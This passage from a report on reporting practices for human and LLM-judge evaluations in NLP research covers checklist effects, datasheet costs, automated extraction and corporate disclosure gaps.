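- **No comparison group.** All the conferences were moving to the same checklist, so nobody knows how scores would have changed without it.
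- **No exact starting date.** Conferences adopted the checklist at different times, and its authors based much of it on one that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2021. Some researchers may have changed their habits early.
- **An uncertain projection.** The old trend rests on only four years. It also couldn't have continued forever, because scores can't exceed 100% and the easiest improvements may have come first.
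- **Other changes in the field.** Evaluations of model output, which report fewer details, became much more common after 2022. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores for new datasets levelled off at about the same time.

Among the three largest conferences, EMNLP had high scores from the start, while ACL and NAACL began lower and caught up. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have helped to standardise reporting, but the gap was already closing before 2022.

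The overall score also includes many details that the checklist doesn't cover. Separating them gives a rough second test:

| Detail reported | In questions D1 to D5? | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators were paid | Yes | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines complete enough to reuse | Yes | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Source of annotators | Yes | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Gender | Yes | 1.0% | 8.3% |
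| Age | Yes | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Number of annotators | No | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Training | No | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Number of items | No | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Annotators per item | No | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Reporting of all five details on the checklist increased, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Reporting of the other four increased by an average of 4.7 points, though it fell for two of them. We would expect this if the checklist worked, but averages over four years can't show whether the increases began before 2022. Reporting of the number of annotators, which isn't among the five, also increased more than reporting of three that are. The pay figure includes unpaid work by authors or colleagues, which accounts for part of its rise.

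An earlier checklist seems to have had a clearer effect. The ACL conferences introduced it in 2020 for computational experiments, and *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, 2023) analyses 10,405 responses to it. After the checklist was introduced, authors reported more about efficiency, model settings and summary statistics. Most of these details are already in a researcher's code or logs, so they take little effort to report. Submissions with more "yes" answers also had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but the correlation also gives authors a reason to tick "yes" when they shouldn't.

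A randomised test would be more convincing. ACL Rolling Review could add detailed questions about human evaluation to half of its submissions, chosen at random, and have people compare the papers without knowing which half each came from. The organisers would also need to measure how long authors spent on the questions.

### Requirements and reviewers

Shared tasks on reproducibility show that organisers can get researchers to complete HEDS by requiring it. The same requirement would take much more time in total at a large conference. Using filters, Mei and colleagues found 351 papers at ACL 2025 with human evaluations of longer texts. Completing sheets for these papers, at an hour and a half to three hours each, would take roughly 500 to 1,000 hours, and rejected submissions would add to this.

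A conference could reduce the work of reporting by requiring the short checklist at submission and a full sheet only from accepted papers whose main claims depend on human judgments. The full sheet would arrive too late for reviewers, but later researchers could use it. Authors would probably still have their files at acceptance.

Conferences could reward researchers who use datasheets to reproduce evaluations by reserving some places for reproduction papers. In Thomson and colleagues' 2024 survey, 64% of respondents said they would submit more of these papers if conferences did this, though they may not do so in practice. More reproductions would give authors a better reason to document their work.

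Reviewers do some checking. ACL Rolling Review warns in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without full review. Completed checklists now appear with accepted papers, so readers can look for mistakes too. But in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that an incomplete or incorrect checklist is not normally enough reason to request an ethics review, and that they may need to alert the editor instead.

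Some omissions still get through. Karamolegkou and colleagues left blank the question of whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work. It is one of two questions that are mandatory for every paper, but the conference published the form anyway. Their paper is a literature survey, so the omission probably did little harm, but software could have caught it at submission.

Reviewers can check whether Section 4 mentions pay, but not whether the evaluators received it. A conference could check this by requesting the raw ratings, payment records and interface, with personal data removed, for a small random sample of accepted papers. Authors would then have a reason to keep their files, but only those sampled would have to submit them.

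### Filling in forms automatically

Evaluation software already holds many of the answers that researchers now type into datasheets by hand. It could fill in the number of outputs and evaluators, the exact question, the scale, the order of the texts, the time each rating took and the number of ratings each person gave. HEDS 3.0 uses JSON files, so this would be technically simple.

Automatic records could also reveal some mistakes that researchers miss. For example, a log of file names could show that the software loaded the wrong summaries. But researchers would still have to report whether an evaluator is a friend of the author, why the group chose those articles and whether a board should have reviewed the plan, because software can't determine these things.

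Language models can extract details from finished papers at low cost. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 running Gemini 3.1 Pro over 1,995 papers, or about €4 per paper. Their human labelling of 41 papers cost about €6,300, or €154 per paper, although this included settling disagreements and producing the answers used to test the models.

Gemini matched the final human labels on 97% of tasks for gender and 91% for the type of payment information, but only 58% for the number of items and 53% for expertise. Newer models will probably do better on all of these, but no model can recover details that a paper doesn't report.

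Extraction would therefore be more useful before publication. A model could check a draft and flag that the summariser group hasn't stated how it chose the 100 articles, while the group can still answer. The model should quote a passage for every answer it finds, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues required for numbers, so that the group can check each answer quickly.

It should also leave fields blank when information is missing. In the audit, the researchers told the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as highly expert. That may be a reasonable shortcut for a survey of thousands of papers, but on a datasheet it would record a guess as fact, and busy authors might approve it without checking.

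The most promising approach is probably to have software fill in the facts it already holds, use a language model to find gaps, and ask the authors a short set of questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether this takes less time than the full HEDS form or produces more accurate answers.

### What companies disclose

Companies that release AI models have different incentives from academic authors, because their evaluation reports also serve as advertising. Dhar and colleagues tried to complete EvalCards for three models using only public documents, and found large gaps:

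| Model | Evaluation details | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Metrics and prompts available, but often only by checking other papers | One average score across six datasets |
| Qwen3 4B Base | No metric for 6 of 11 benchmarks | None found |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | No metric for any of 13 benchmarks | A blog post mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings |

OLMo 2, from a non-profit institute that publishes its models openly, had the best documentation of the three. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results don't show what their developers disclose today.

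The blog post for Gemini Flash 2.0 also gave no detailed account of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Readers couldn't tell how many people took part, what they tried or how they decided an answer was harmful. An EvalCard has a space for outside risk assessments, but not for the number, expertise, training or pay of the people who ran a test.

A company may have good reasons to keep its training data or unreleased products secret, but those reasons rarely apply to the basic facts of a human evaluation. If a company announces that people prefer its new model, it could state how many people compared the answers, what it asked them, what it paid them and how it chose the prompts, without revealing how the model works.

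The cards omit similar details about automatic judges. OLMo 2's card includes a score of 29.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The card names the benchmark and metric but has no field for the judge.

### A record for an LLM judge

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's exact model and version, its prompts and decision rules, how researchers handled the input, the sampling settings, and how they checked the results. A useful record would also cover the equivalents of some questions about human evaluators. If the summariser group used a judge, its record might look like this:

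| Detail | Example | Closest equivalent for human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and dates of use | Who the evaluators were |
| Prompt | Full text, including the definition of fluency and the scale | Instructions |
| Input | One complete summary, without the article | What evaluators saw |
| Sampling | Five scores per summary at temperature 1, averaged | Number of ratings per item |
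| Invalid answers | Retry once, then leave blank; 4 of 1,500 blank | Excluded or missing ratings |
| Links to the systems | The judge and one summariser come from the same company | Authors who rate their own system |
| Check against people | 100 summaries not used to write the prompt | A test of the evaluators |

Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. Five runs of one model still share the same training and many of the same biases, so the record should list them as repeated scores from one judge rather than as scores from five people.

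The input needs a careful description because it can affect a comparison between models. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared six models at labelling papers, the three proprietary models received each paper in full, while the three open-weight models received only selected or shortened text. The proprietary models' labels matched the final human labels 72–80% of the time, and the open-weight models' labels 63–67%. Without a description of the input, a reader would probably attribute the whole gap to the models.

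Researchers should also keep the judge's original answers, because a company can withdraw a model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can run it again. While the model remains available, another laboratory can repeat the evaluation with the same judge, which is rarely possible with human evaluators.

A script can write most of this record from the evaluation code, so it takes far less work than a HEDS sheet. Checking the model's answers against people's takes the most work. Mei and colleagues refined their prompts on 26 papers, tested them on another 125 that people had already coded, and reported the model's answers only for questions where it was right more than 75% of the time. The summariser group would need people to rate the 100 summaries, and that small human evaluation would need its own datasheet.
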